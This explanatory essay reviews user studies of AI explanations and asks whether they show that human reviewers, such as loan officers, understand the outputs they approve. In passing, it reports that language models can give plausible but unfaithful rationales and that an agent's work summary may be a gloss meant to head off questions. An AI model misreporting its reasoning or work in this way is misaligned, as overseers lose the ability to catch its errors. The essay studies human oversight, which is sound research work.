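# Can User Studies of AI Explanations Show That Reviewers Understand the Outputs They Approve?

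## What does it mean for a reviewer to understand an AI output, and what is a user study?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI outputs understandable to the people who use them, check them or are affected by them. Much of it deals with machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past data and whose workings are often unclear even to their developers. The usual remedy is to attach an explanation to each output, meaning information intended to show why the system produced it. Many organisations also have a reviewer who must accept, change or reject each output before it takes effect. To find out whether explanations help reviewers understand what they approve, researchers mostly run user studies, which are experiments that compare people's performance or answers on tasks done with and without an explanation.

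Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loan applications based on each applicant's income, debts, employment and credit record. A loan officer sees each decision with an explanation and confirms or overturns it. The model has rejected an application from a self-employed baker, and the explanation lists a short credit history and an irregular income as the main reasons.

The officer could understand how the model works in general (for instance, that it weighs credit history heavily for everyone), why it rejected the baker, or whether the rejection is right. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), one of the founding papers on testing explanations, calls knowledge of a model's general patterns "global" and knowledge of the reasons for one decision "local". Its example of a local question is why a particular loan application failed.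 Neither kind of knowledge settles whether the decision is right. The officer may know exactly which inputs led the model to reject the loan without knowing whether the baker would repay. She may also know that the rejection is wrong, because the file contains a supply contract that the model had no field for, without knowing anything about how the model works.

Approval depends most on whether the verdict is right, because a verdict takes effect once the reviewer confirms it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for human oversight, written partly in response to the European Union's legal requirement that people oversee high-risk systems. It describes error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it. An officer who can do that for the baker's application protects him and the bank, even if she could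 not describe how the model works.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) define understanding formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let *f* be the function that gives the correct verdict for every application and *g* the function that gives the model's verdict. The model errs on application *X* when *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*). A person has her own approximations of *f*, of *g* and of where they differ, and researchers can measure her understanding of each by how often her answers match the truth. When there are only two possible verdicts and she can see the model's, knowing whether the model erred is the same as knowing the correct verdict, because if rejection is wrong, approval is right. Chen and colleagues list loan officers among the people whose main goal is to understand *f*. Applicants may care more about *g*, since the model's verdict affects them.

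Their main theoretical result is that most explanations, because they derive from *g*, can improve a person's grasp of *g* but not of *f* or the model's errors, unless she brings some knowledge of the task herself. The baker's explanation names his irregular income, which helps the officer judge the verdict only if she already knows how much irregular income matters for a baker. In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with the model more often once the researchers had removed anything from the task that participants could have intuitions about. They say this supports their theorems but does not directly confirm them.

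In lending, a "right" verdict can mean one that correctly predicts whether the applicant would repay. Nobody can check this when the decision is made, and the bank never finds out for the applicants it rejects. "Right" can also mean that the verdict fits the facts on file and the bank's lending policy, which an officer can check. An experimenter has to choose one of these meanings before scoring anyone's answers.

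### What the reviewer sees

Explanations come in several forms, which give the officer different information. The most common in experiments is feature attribution, which scores each input by how far it pushed the verdict one way or the other. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP compute these scores after the fact and only approximate the model's workings. The scores may therefore misstate what drove the verdict. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the verdict.

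A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the model's decision. For example, the model would have approved the baker if he had had two more years of credit history. An example-based explanation presents his application alongside similar past ones and shows how those loans turned out.

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, can also write out its reasons in ordinary prose. These reasons can be plausible, meaning they sound reasonable to a reader, without being faithful, a distinction that *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) restates from earlier work. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions such reasons, partly because language models can produce coherent but misleading rationales. However, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' stated reasons improved predictions of those models' behaviour, with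 absolute gains of 3.8% to 10.8%. The predictors were also language models, so it is unclear what a loan officer would learn from the same text.

The newest kind is the record of an AI agent's work. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a software agent's record contains its tool calls, their results and a running commentary, often with a summary at the end. If an agent had assembled the baker's file, the officer could look up every registry query it ran, but she might still miss a mistake. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long records. Summarising the steps gave them less to read but could hide errors.

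Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, adds a worry about the summaries. An agent may report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That sentence reads the same whether it is a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions. A reader can tell which it is only from the surrounding record, which includes the changes themselves and the reason the newer version was the right one to keep. Lumbroso also notes that someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a rule that only requires a person to approve or reject it, so the officer's click on "confirm" is not evidence of whether the officer understood the output.

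### Understanding as a set of abilities

If clicking approve is not evidence that a reviewer understands an output, the evidence must come from something else we can observe. An influential proposal from philosophers and psychologists who work on explainable AI treats understanding as a set of abilities that a person may have regarding a system or one of its outputs. They group these abilities into six clusters, illustrated here with the loan officer.

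| Ability | What the loan officer can do |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Read the output for what it is: a recommendation to reject |
| Assessing | Judge accurately when a verdict is inadequate, or too likely to be |
| Predicting | Estimate what verdict the model will give on another application |
| Intervening | Find what to change, in the application or in the model, to get a particular result |
| Explaining | Say which inputs led to the rejection, and how |
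| Designing | Specify the parts of a lending model and how they must work together to meet set requirements |

The list runs roughly from less to more demanding abilities, but a person can have a demanding ability and lack an easier one. Someone without knowledge of lending might be able to explain how the model reached its verdict but not assess whether the verdict was appropriate. For approval, the ability to assess matters most, and most of the others matter to the extent that they help with it. An officer who can predict the model's verdicts may notice when one looks unusual for the model, and an officer who can explain a verdict may spot that it rests on a mistyped figure.

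In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) draw a different distinction, between comprehension ("knowing that") and enabledness ("knowing how" to do or decide something). Each can be shallow or deep. In their clearest example, native speakers of English use the present progressive ("she is baking") correctly but mostly cannot state the rule, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. A diligent student of English may be able to recite the rule and still stumble in conversation. Banks presumably employ both types. A veteran may sense that a verdict is bad without being able to say why, while a trainee who knows the lending manual by heart may approve it.

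Buschmeier and colleagues think the extreme cases are rare, because doing and comprehending reinforce each other. They also apply the scheme to a loan, but from the customer's side. A rejected client asks a bank's website what would have happened with a higher income or a smaller loan, and gradually learns that small changes to several inputs may do more than a large change to one. The client gets better at predicting the bank's decisions, but the exercise doesn't show whether those decisions are good.

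Describing understanding as a set of abilities is useful because researchers can set a task for each ability and mark the answers. For example, they can give the officer twenty applications, some with wrong verdicts, and count how many of the wrong ones she catches. Buschmeier and colleagues go further and say that comprehension only becomes observable through abilities. A person's own rating of how well she understands is not a substitute for such a test, because she can feel that she understands without having the ability.

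Critics object that a person may understand and still fail the test because she lacks the words or the time. She may also pass without understanding, by repeating an explanation she has not grasped or by guessing, which is easy when there are only two possible verdicts. Defenders answer that a better test should expose parroting and luck, by making people explain in their own words or giving them a range of altered cases. That is a fair answer, but in giving it they concede that any test is a fallible sign of understanding. There is also a more practical gap when it comes to approval, because having an ability doesn't mean using it every time. An officer who is able to catch a wrong rejection may not have used that ability when she reviewed the baker's file late on a Friday.

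### How researchers build a user study

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its explanations help officers catch wrong verdicts. It recruits 200 officers and gives each the same 40 past applications, on ten of which the model was wrong by a standard that the researchers fixed beforehand. Half the officers see the model's verdict with an explanation. The other half see the verdict alone. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

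The officers who see only the verdict are the control group, known in this kind of research as the AI-only condition. If the bank had instead compared officers who saw verdicts and explanations with officers who had no AI, any improvement might have come from the verdicts alone.

The researchers assign each officer to a group at random, in effect by tossing a coin. If officers could choose, the conscientious ones might pick the explanations, and the researchers would end up measuring conscientiousness instead of the effect of the explanations. With random assignment, the groups still differ, but only by chance, which statisticians know how to allow for.

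The outcome measure is what the researchers count, which here is the share of the ten wrong verdicts that an officer overturns. Other studies count correct decisions overall, count how often participants correctly guess the model's output without seeing it (forward simulation), or ask people how well they understood. These measures can disagree, and some studies collect several. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's finished run as a chat with people who reviewed it as a workflow. It measured how many of the agent's steps they could recall, how accurately they answered questions about the process, how well they thought they understood it and, separately, whether they could validate what the agent had done. The workflow group recalled significantly more of the major steps. The workflow gave clearer support for catching the agent's mistakes when the error was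 visible in its structure. A person can remember every step of a run and still miss another kind of error, such as the agent treating a fictional place on a CV as a real European location.

In the bank example, officers without explanations overturn 50% of the wrong verdicts on average, and officers with explanations overturn 58%. The effect size is the difference, 8 percentage points. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, to compare studies with different outcome measures. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the standardised effect is 8 / 20 = 0.4.

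A different 200 officers would have given a somewhat different number, and the confidence interval indicates by how much. With 100 officers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), about 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the 8-point estimate, from about 2.5 to 13.5 points. If the bank repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 20 officers per group, the same estimate would have an interval from about −5 to 20 points, and the bank could not rule out that the explanations do harm. Small samples are common in this field. Of the 121 user studies that *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed, 81 had fewer than 100 participants.

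Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis, sample size, outcome measure and analysis before they collect any data. This guards against selective reporting, such as measuring twenty things and reporting only the one that came out well. If explanations had no effect and the twenty measures were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

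Even a large preregistered study supports conclusions only about averages. Some officers who saw explanations will have caught fewer errors than the typical officer who didn't.

### How often anyone runs one

Some evaluations of explanation methods involve people other than the intended users, and some involve no people at all. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels that the field still uses. In application-grounded evaluation, real users, such as loan officers deciding on loan applications, do the real task or perhaps a shortened version of it. This is expensive, but it directly tests what the system is for. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. The bank could also use this comparison to learn whether its software's explanations help more than a colleague's.

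Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to find than loan officers, might choose the better of two explanations or predict a toy model's outputs. The results are evidence about which explanations people can follow in general, but weaker evidence about lending. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers score the explanation on a formal property used as a proxy for intelligibility, such as how few inputs it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the property or the type of model. Such a score is at best indirect evidence that a reviewer understands an output, because no reviewer was tested.

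In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many papers test their methods on people. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of them also contained terms that pointed to testing with people. Three team members scored each of these by hand and found that 16 were off topic, 109 included no test with people and 128 did include one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

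The true share is probably higher. The published search terms pair "human" or "user" with words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". It could also miss one that describes its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated its method with users. They also point out that even if their own count were too low by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly, but by either one, most new explanation methods are published without being tested on people.

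Of the 128 papers with human tests, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many of the evaluations, researchers only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, or asked whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one.

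## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Prediction is the easiest of the six abilities to test because researchers can check a person's answer against the model's output, without settling whether the baker deserved his loan. They run the model on an application, hide its decision, and ask the officer what she thinks the model decided. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of this test in 2017, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, and researchers have used both since.

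### How the two tests work

A forward simulation test usually has a training phase and a test phase. In the bank's version, an officer first studies 20 past applications along with the model's verdict on each, to get a sense of what it tends to reject. She then predicts the model's verdicts on 20 new applications. Her score is the share of her predictions that match the model's verdicts, even when those verdicts were mistaken. Officers in the explanation group also see explanations, during training only or in both phases, depending on the design.

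In counterfactual simulation, the officer sees the baker's application and the model's rejection of it. The researchers then change the application, for instance by adding four years of credit history, and ask her what the model would decide now. Officers in the explanation group also see an explanation of the original rejection. Despite its name, this test works with any form of explanation, including explanations that don't involve a changed input.

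Someone who guesses between two equally common verdicts will be right about half the time. If the model rejected 90% of the applications, a person could score 90% by always answering "reject" while knowing almost nothing about the model, so researchers try to balance the verdicts. Even on 20 balanced questions, about 6% of guessers get 14 or more right by luck, and about 0.6% get 16 or more.

A high score doesn't show that the explanation helped, because people can often predict a model without one. In counterfactual tests, "same answer as before" is a good guess whenever the change is small. The quantity of interest is therefore the gain:

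gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If officers predict 70% of verdicts correctly without explanations and 76% with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. The gain can be negative when explanations mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* contains a normalised version, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. Here, that is 6 / (100 − 70) = 0.2, so the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. Normalising helps when comparing easy and hard tasks, but the figure becomes unstable when people are nearly perfect without explanations.

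### Leakage

An explanation can reveal the model's verdict without teaching people anything about the model, a problem researchers call leakage. If the officer has to predict the verdict on a new application, and the explanation beside it reads "main reasons for rejection: short credit history", she can get the answer from the word "rejection". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed to three earlier experiments with this problem, which had asked people to predict the model's output on the same items that the explanations described. They also noted that LIME, the attribution method mentioned above, includes an estimate of the model's output, which participants can read off.

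To keep explanations from giving away the model's answer, studies usually explain one set of items and test people on another, so that participants have to apply what they learned from the explanation. Counterfactual simulation also does this, because participants see an explanation for the original application and answer a question about an altered version. A third option is to highlight the parts of the input the model used without revealing its output.

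People can also score well on prediction tests by ignoring the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, an experienced officer can predict about 90% of its decisions by judging each application on its merits and assuming the model will agree. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing their test cases, which in this example would mean using equal numbers of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct rejections and wrong rejections. They told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it.

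### The first controlled tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of facts about people to classify them as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new items again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for altered items before and after seeing explanations of the originals.

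The study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a short rule that nearly guarantees the output; a "prototype" method, which shows the most similar known case; a "decision boundary" method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips; and a composite of all four.

Two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11.25 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 20), and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (roughly 1 to 18). The other estimates ranged from −2.6 to +7.4 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Hase and Bansal reported twenty comparisons (five methods, split by task and, separately, by type of test), so chance alone could easily have produced one of the two significant results. The students also saw the training examples twice, and no separate group went through both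 rounds without explanations, so part of any gain may come from seeing the examples again.

One failure shows why a correct-looking explanation may not help people predict a model's output. The network had rated a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced that word with "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied. After people saw explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted the network's rating of the altered sentence.

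The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system reached its output. These ratings gave almost no indication of who would predict correctly. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On the income task, the composite explanation had one of the highest average ratings, 5.10, but a gain in accuracy of only 0.33 points.

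### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Hase and Bansal could compare methods but not say why one helped more than another, because LIME and Anchor differ in many ways at once. Developers have generally assumed that faithfulness matters most. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only faithfulness.

To do this, they needed to know exactly what drove the output, so they used a simulated AI instead of a real model. They randomly generated wiggly lines of 200 points and added to each a bump (class A) or a dip (class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The random wiggles were about as large as the bump, which made it hard to spot unaided. The simulated AI classified every line correctly by this rule. Participants saw each line with a coloured band, like the heatmaps that attribution methods produce, supposedly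 marking what the AI had relied on. The band showed where to look but not whether the line had a bump or a dip there, so it could not reveal the class.

The researchers then shifted the band sideways. In the fully correct version, the band covered the true region, apart from some added noise. In the other versions, only 85%, 70% or 55% of the band did, and the rest covered a neighbouring stretch unrelated to the class. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned each to one version. Each person made 20 training predictions, with the AI's decision shown after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Afterwards, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used. Baer and colleagues preregistered the sample size, hypotheses and analysis.

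| Correctness of explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Chance is .500, so people with the two worst explanations did barely better than guessing. People with fully correct explanations averaged .690, but almost none of them scored near that average, because the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of 20 right, whereas guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one such person. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 15. Less faithful explanations reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model, while everyone else scored about the same as they would have anyway.

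Only 14 of the 51 people given fully correct explanations named the rule in their written answers, and 12 of those 14 were high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the band without being able to describe it, which would be the native speaker's kind of understanding from the previous section. Others may have formed a wrong theory that happened to give the right answers. Baer and colleagues can't tell these two cases apart, and they treat the written answers as exploratory because brief free-text answers are hard to code. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote only about the coloured band, not the line beneath it.

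Two tests compared each pair of groups. The first checked whether accuracy was lower with the less correct explanation. Small or noisy studies often miss a real drop, so the second, a non-inferiority test, checked whether the data could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which in this experiment means two extra mistakes in 20. The researchers chose that threshold based on their judgement of what would matter. If the first test finds no drop and the second rules out a large one, there is decent evidence that the difference is unimportant. If the first finds no drop but the second can't rule out a large one, the result is inconclusive.

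Going from 70% to 55% correct gave the first kind of result, with accuracy falling by 1.9 points and the second test ruling out a fall of 10. Going from 100% to 70% clearly reduced accuracy, by 14.6 points. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7, so it included both no effect and a drop well past the 10-point threshold. The first test just missed significance (p = .059), and the second did not come close to ruling out a large drop (p = .206). Part of the reason was the two clusters, which made accuracy vary more than expected. Baer and colleagues had planned their sample for a standard deviation of .173, but it was .237 in the fully correct group.

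An answer would be most useful in this range, because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by that much. A bank choosing between two products, one somewhat more faithful than the other, can't learn from this study whether its officers would notice the difference.

Every group got an explanation, so the study doesn't measure the gain over having no explanation, and it can't distinguish explanations that gave no usable information from ones that drew attention to the wrong place. The task was deliberately abstract, which kept participants from relying on prior knowledge. A loan officer has plenty of prior knowledge, which might help her disregard a slightly wrong explanation or might lead her to see sense in it that isn't there.

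### Language models that explain themselves

The reasons that language models give for their answers can be tested the same way, by checking whether they help people predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) set up the approach that most later studies adapt. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The paper proposed two measures, both based on the follow-up questions to which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the model's real answer matches the one the reader inferred. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, so an explanation scores higher if it supports predictions about a more varied set.

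In the experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning. They gave their reasoning either before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it, as a justification. Language models wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, with no clear difference between the two kinds of explanation.

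A model's explanation can lead people to mispredict its other answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because few people in a Muslim-majority country eat pork. A reader might then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

Chen and colleagues had no group that predicted without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the 80% accuracy readers would have reached anyway. When they forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does respond to what the explanation contains. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent, and the correlation between these ratings and precision was about 0.01. On this evidence, a more plausible explanation is no more likely to help a reader predict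 the model.

Only one of the 2026 studies covered here compared people's predictions with and without explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to questions from the same yes-or-no dataset and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. The study used 50 questions, with seven altered versions of each. Some alterations added background facts, some swapped a key word for a near-synonym, and some changed "all" to "some". Participants predicted without the explanation in one phase and with it in the other.

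In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy at predicting the model's output rose from .614 to .634 with explanations, while their average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Each phase had 700 scored predictions, so the gain is 14 more correct answers. If the predictions are treated as independent, which is a simplification, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, larger than the 2-point gain.

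The type of alteration affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. People correctly predicted 82% of the "all to some" changes before seeing any explanation, mostly, it seems, by assuming the model would repeat its answer. When the alteration reversed an assumption in the question, they were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, and explanations raised that only to 40%. Judging by the participants' notes, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also covered the new question, but hurt when they contained a vivid but irrelevant detail. For example, one participant used a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs to make a wrong prediction about police officers.

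The other 2026 studies used language models as the predictors, and their gains are much bigger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, drawn mostly from real records such as patient files and bank marketing data. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. But for each explaining model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a vehicle and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the victims' genders were swapped.

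An explanation can also help with prediction for a reason that has little to do with the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one short passage, and asked it to predict how three smaller models would answer the second question. Chains of thought raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4.

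The chains of thought were then swapped between models. Reasoning from one model, Llama 3, raised accuracy in predicting Llama 3 by 24.0 points and in predicting the other two models by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain probably came from facts about the passage that would help anyone answer the question, and the rest from something specific to the model. This problem is similar to leakage but subtler. The explanation doesn't contain the model's answer, but it makes the question easier to answer, and the right answer is usually a correct prediction for a model that is usually right.

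Explanations can also come from tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. One model misdescribed a small piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then had Claude Opus 4.8, a strong predictor, predict whether particular edits would change particular behaviours, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus one of three such tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two other families of predictors.

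Karvonen and colleagues measured each behaviour over 30 responses because the same language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns. A test that scores predictions against a single response will sometimes mark down a person who knew what the model usually does. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Studies that take one answer per question, including *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have some of this noise in every score.

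### Can a model stand in for the participant?

If language models predicted other models the way people do, researchers could run user studies without the expense of human participants. The idea of replacing participants with programs predates current language models. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small machine-learning programs on the information a participant would see and measured how well the programs answered the study's questions. When one explanation helped the programs clearly more than another, it also helped people more, both in published studies (including Hase and Bansal's) and in a new one. The researchers proposed using the programs to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

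That seems right, because a program's failure is better evidence about people than its success. If a program can't extract the answer from an explanation after thousands of examples, the information probably isn't there for a loan officer to find. But people can fail at a task that a program could learn. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the fully correct band showed participants exactly where to look, and a trained program would presumably have mastered the task, yet more than half of the participants scored below 16 out of 20.

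Language models looked like a more direct substitute at first. In the 2023 study of eagles and penguins, GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.486 and 0.504, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the researchers had found free prediction too subjective, so they narrowed the task to judging whether a text implies a given answer, and told everyone how to treat missing knowledge. Even then, people agreed only moderately with one another.

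Free prediction gave a different result in Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers. The model judge and the humans made the same yes-or-no prediction about 60% of the time, when coin flips would match about half the time. If yes and no were equally common, that is a kappa of about 0.2. Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15, but people's by only 2. Unlike the volunteers, the model judges could decide that the first answer didn't settle the second. This may account for some of the gap, since an explanation can lead a judge to make a prediction when it would otherwise have abstained. The model judges also saw a broader set of explanations. Neither difference looks big enough to explain the gap between 15 points and 2.

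The gap between the two model judges is itself a problem, because it means the gain depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which could already infer a good deal from the transcript and then followed confident claims that were often wrong. An expert loan officer might resemble either kind of predictor, and no experiment on models can settle which. Hong and Roth also leave open how closely their automated judges' scores match those of human readers.

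### What a prediction score tells a reviewer who can see the output

The officer with the baker's file can already see the model's rejection, so she doesn't need to predict it. Her job is to judge whether it is right, and a person can have either skill without the other.

In Hase and Bansal's balanced test, the model is wrong on half the items, so the test isolates knowledge of the model but gives no credit for knowledge of the subject. If the items were loan decisions, an officer who knew lending perfectly and assumed the model did too would predict the correct verdict every time and score 50%, no better than chance. Yet she would catch every error if she saw the model's actual verdicts. A colleague who had learned the model's habits perfectly but knew nothing about lending would score 100% and have no idea which half of the verdicts to overturn.

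Baer and colleagues argue that explanations should at least help people predict a model in a simple controlled task, because explanations that can't do this are unlikely to improve real decisions. This is plausible for tasks like theirs, where people have no outside knowledge and can learn about the right answer only through the explanation. It is less convincing for the bank, where an explanation that draws the officer's attention to a mistyped income may help her catch a wrong verdict even if it teaches her nothing about how the model will treat the next applicant.

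Counterfactual simulation fits the officer's needs better than forward simulation because it starts from an output she can see. If she correctly predicts that the model would have approved the same baker as a salaried employee, she has found that the rejection depended on the baker's employment status. She must still judge whether that is a good reason to refuse a loan. She may not need to make the prediction, though. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can change the input and rerun it, so a bank could let officers resubmit altered applications and see the result without any explanation.

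None of these experiments measured what participants would do with a wrong output. Baer and colleagues' simulated AI never made a mistake, so an explanation that was faithful to the AI was also always correct about the task. They propose a follow-up that varies faithfulness and correctness separately, so that some participants see an accurate account of bad reasoning and researchers can test whether they notice.

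## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A bank employs loan officers to make correct decisions, so the most direct test of an explanation is whether officers who see it decide correctly more often. Most experiments of this kind include cases where the AI is wrong, so they also record how people respond to incorrect outputs.

### Three groups

A full experiment has three groups. In the bank's version, one group of officers decides 100 past applications with no AI, another sees the AI's verdict on each application, and another sees the verdict with an explanation. Suppose the officers working alone get 70 right on average, those with verdicts get 78, and those with verdicts and explanations get 80.4. (These figures are invented too.)

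The software vendor could truthfully say that its explainable system adds 10.4 points, but 8 of those come from the verdicts. Only the comparison with the AI-only group isolates the effect of the explanation, which is 2.4 points here.

Researchers still need the officers working alone to tell whether the AI helps at all, and whether people and AI do better together than apart. They call it complementary performance, or synergy, when the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Beating only the person is easier, because a poor decision maker can do it by copying a good AI. Combinations fall short when people accept the AI's output when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance).

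### How accuracy can rise while officers catch fewer errors

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of the 100 applications. Officers without explanations accept 90% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. Officers with explanations accept 98% of the right verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones. There are only two possible verdicts, so overturning a wrong one always gives the right decision.

| Average per officer | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
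|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, of 80 | 72 | 78.4 |
| Right verdicts overturned | 8 | 1.6 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong verdicts caught | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80.4 |

The explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered the share of wrong verdicts that officers caught from 30% to 10%. Accuracy rose because officers accepted nearly every verdict, and 80% of the AI's verdicts were right, so an officer who confirmed them all without reading would score 80%. Although the officers with explanations let 18 of the 20 wrong verdicts through, they even meet the definition of complementary performance, since their 80.4% accuracy is higher than both the AI's 80% and the 70% they would have scored alone.

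Whether the same change in behaviour counts as an improvement depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *p*, the change in accuracy is

8*p* − 20(1 − *p*) percentage points,

because officers accept 8 points more of the right verdicts and catch 20 points fewer of the wrong ones. This is positive only when *p* is above about 71%. With an AI that is right on 60% of cases, the same explanations would lower the score from 66 to 62.8. The researchers choose the cases, so they partly determine whether an explanation that makes people more trusting will look helpful.

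Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. A bank may care much more about approving a bad loan than about an officer needlessly overturning a correct AI verdict, and it may have hired the reviewer to catch bad loans. To show whether explanations help with that, researchers need to report decisions on right and wrong verdicts separately. Ideally, they would also distinguish a person's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept, which the next section discusses.

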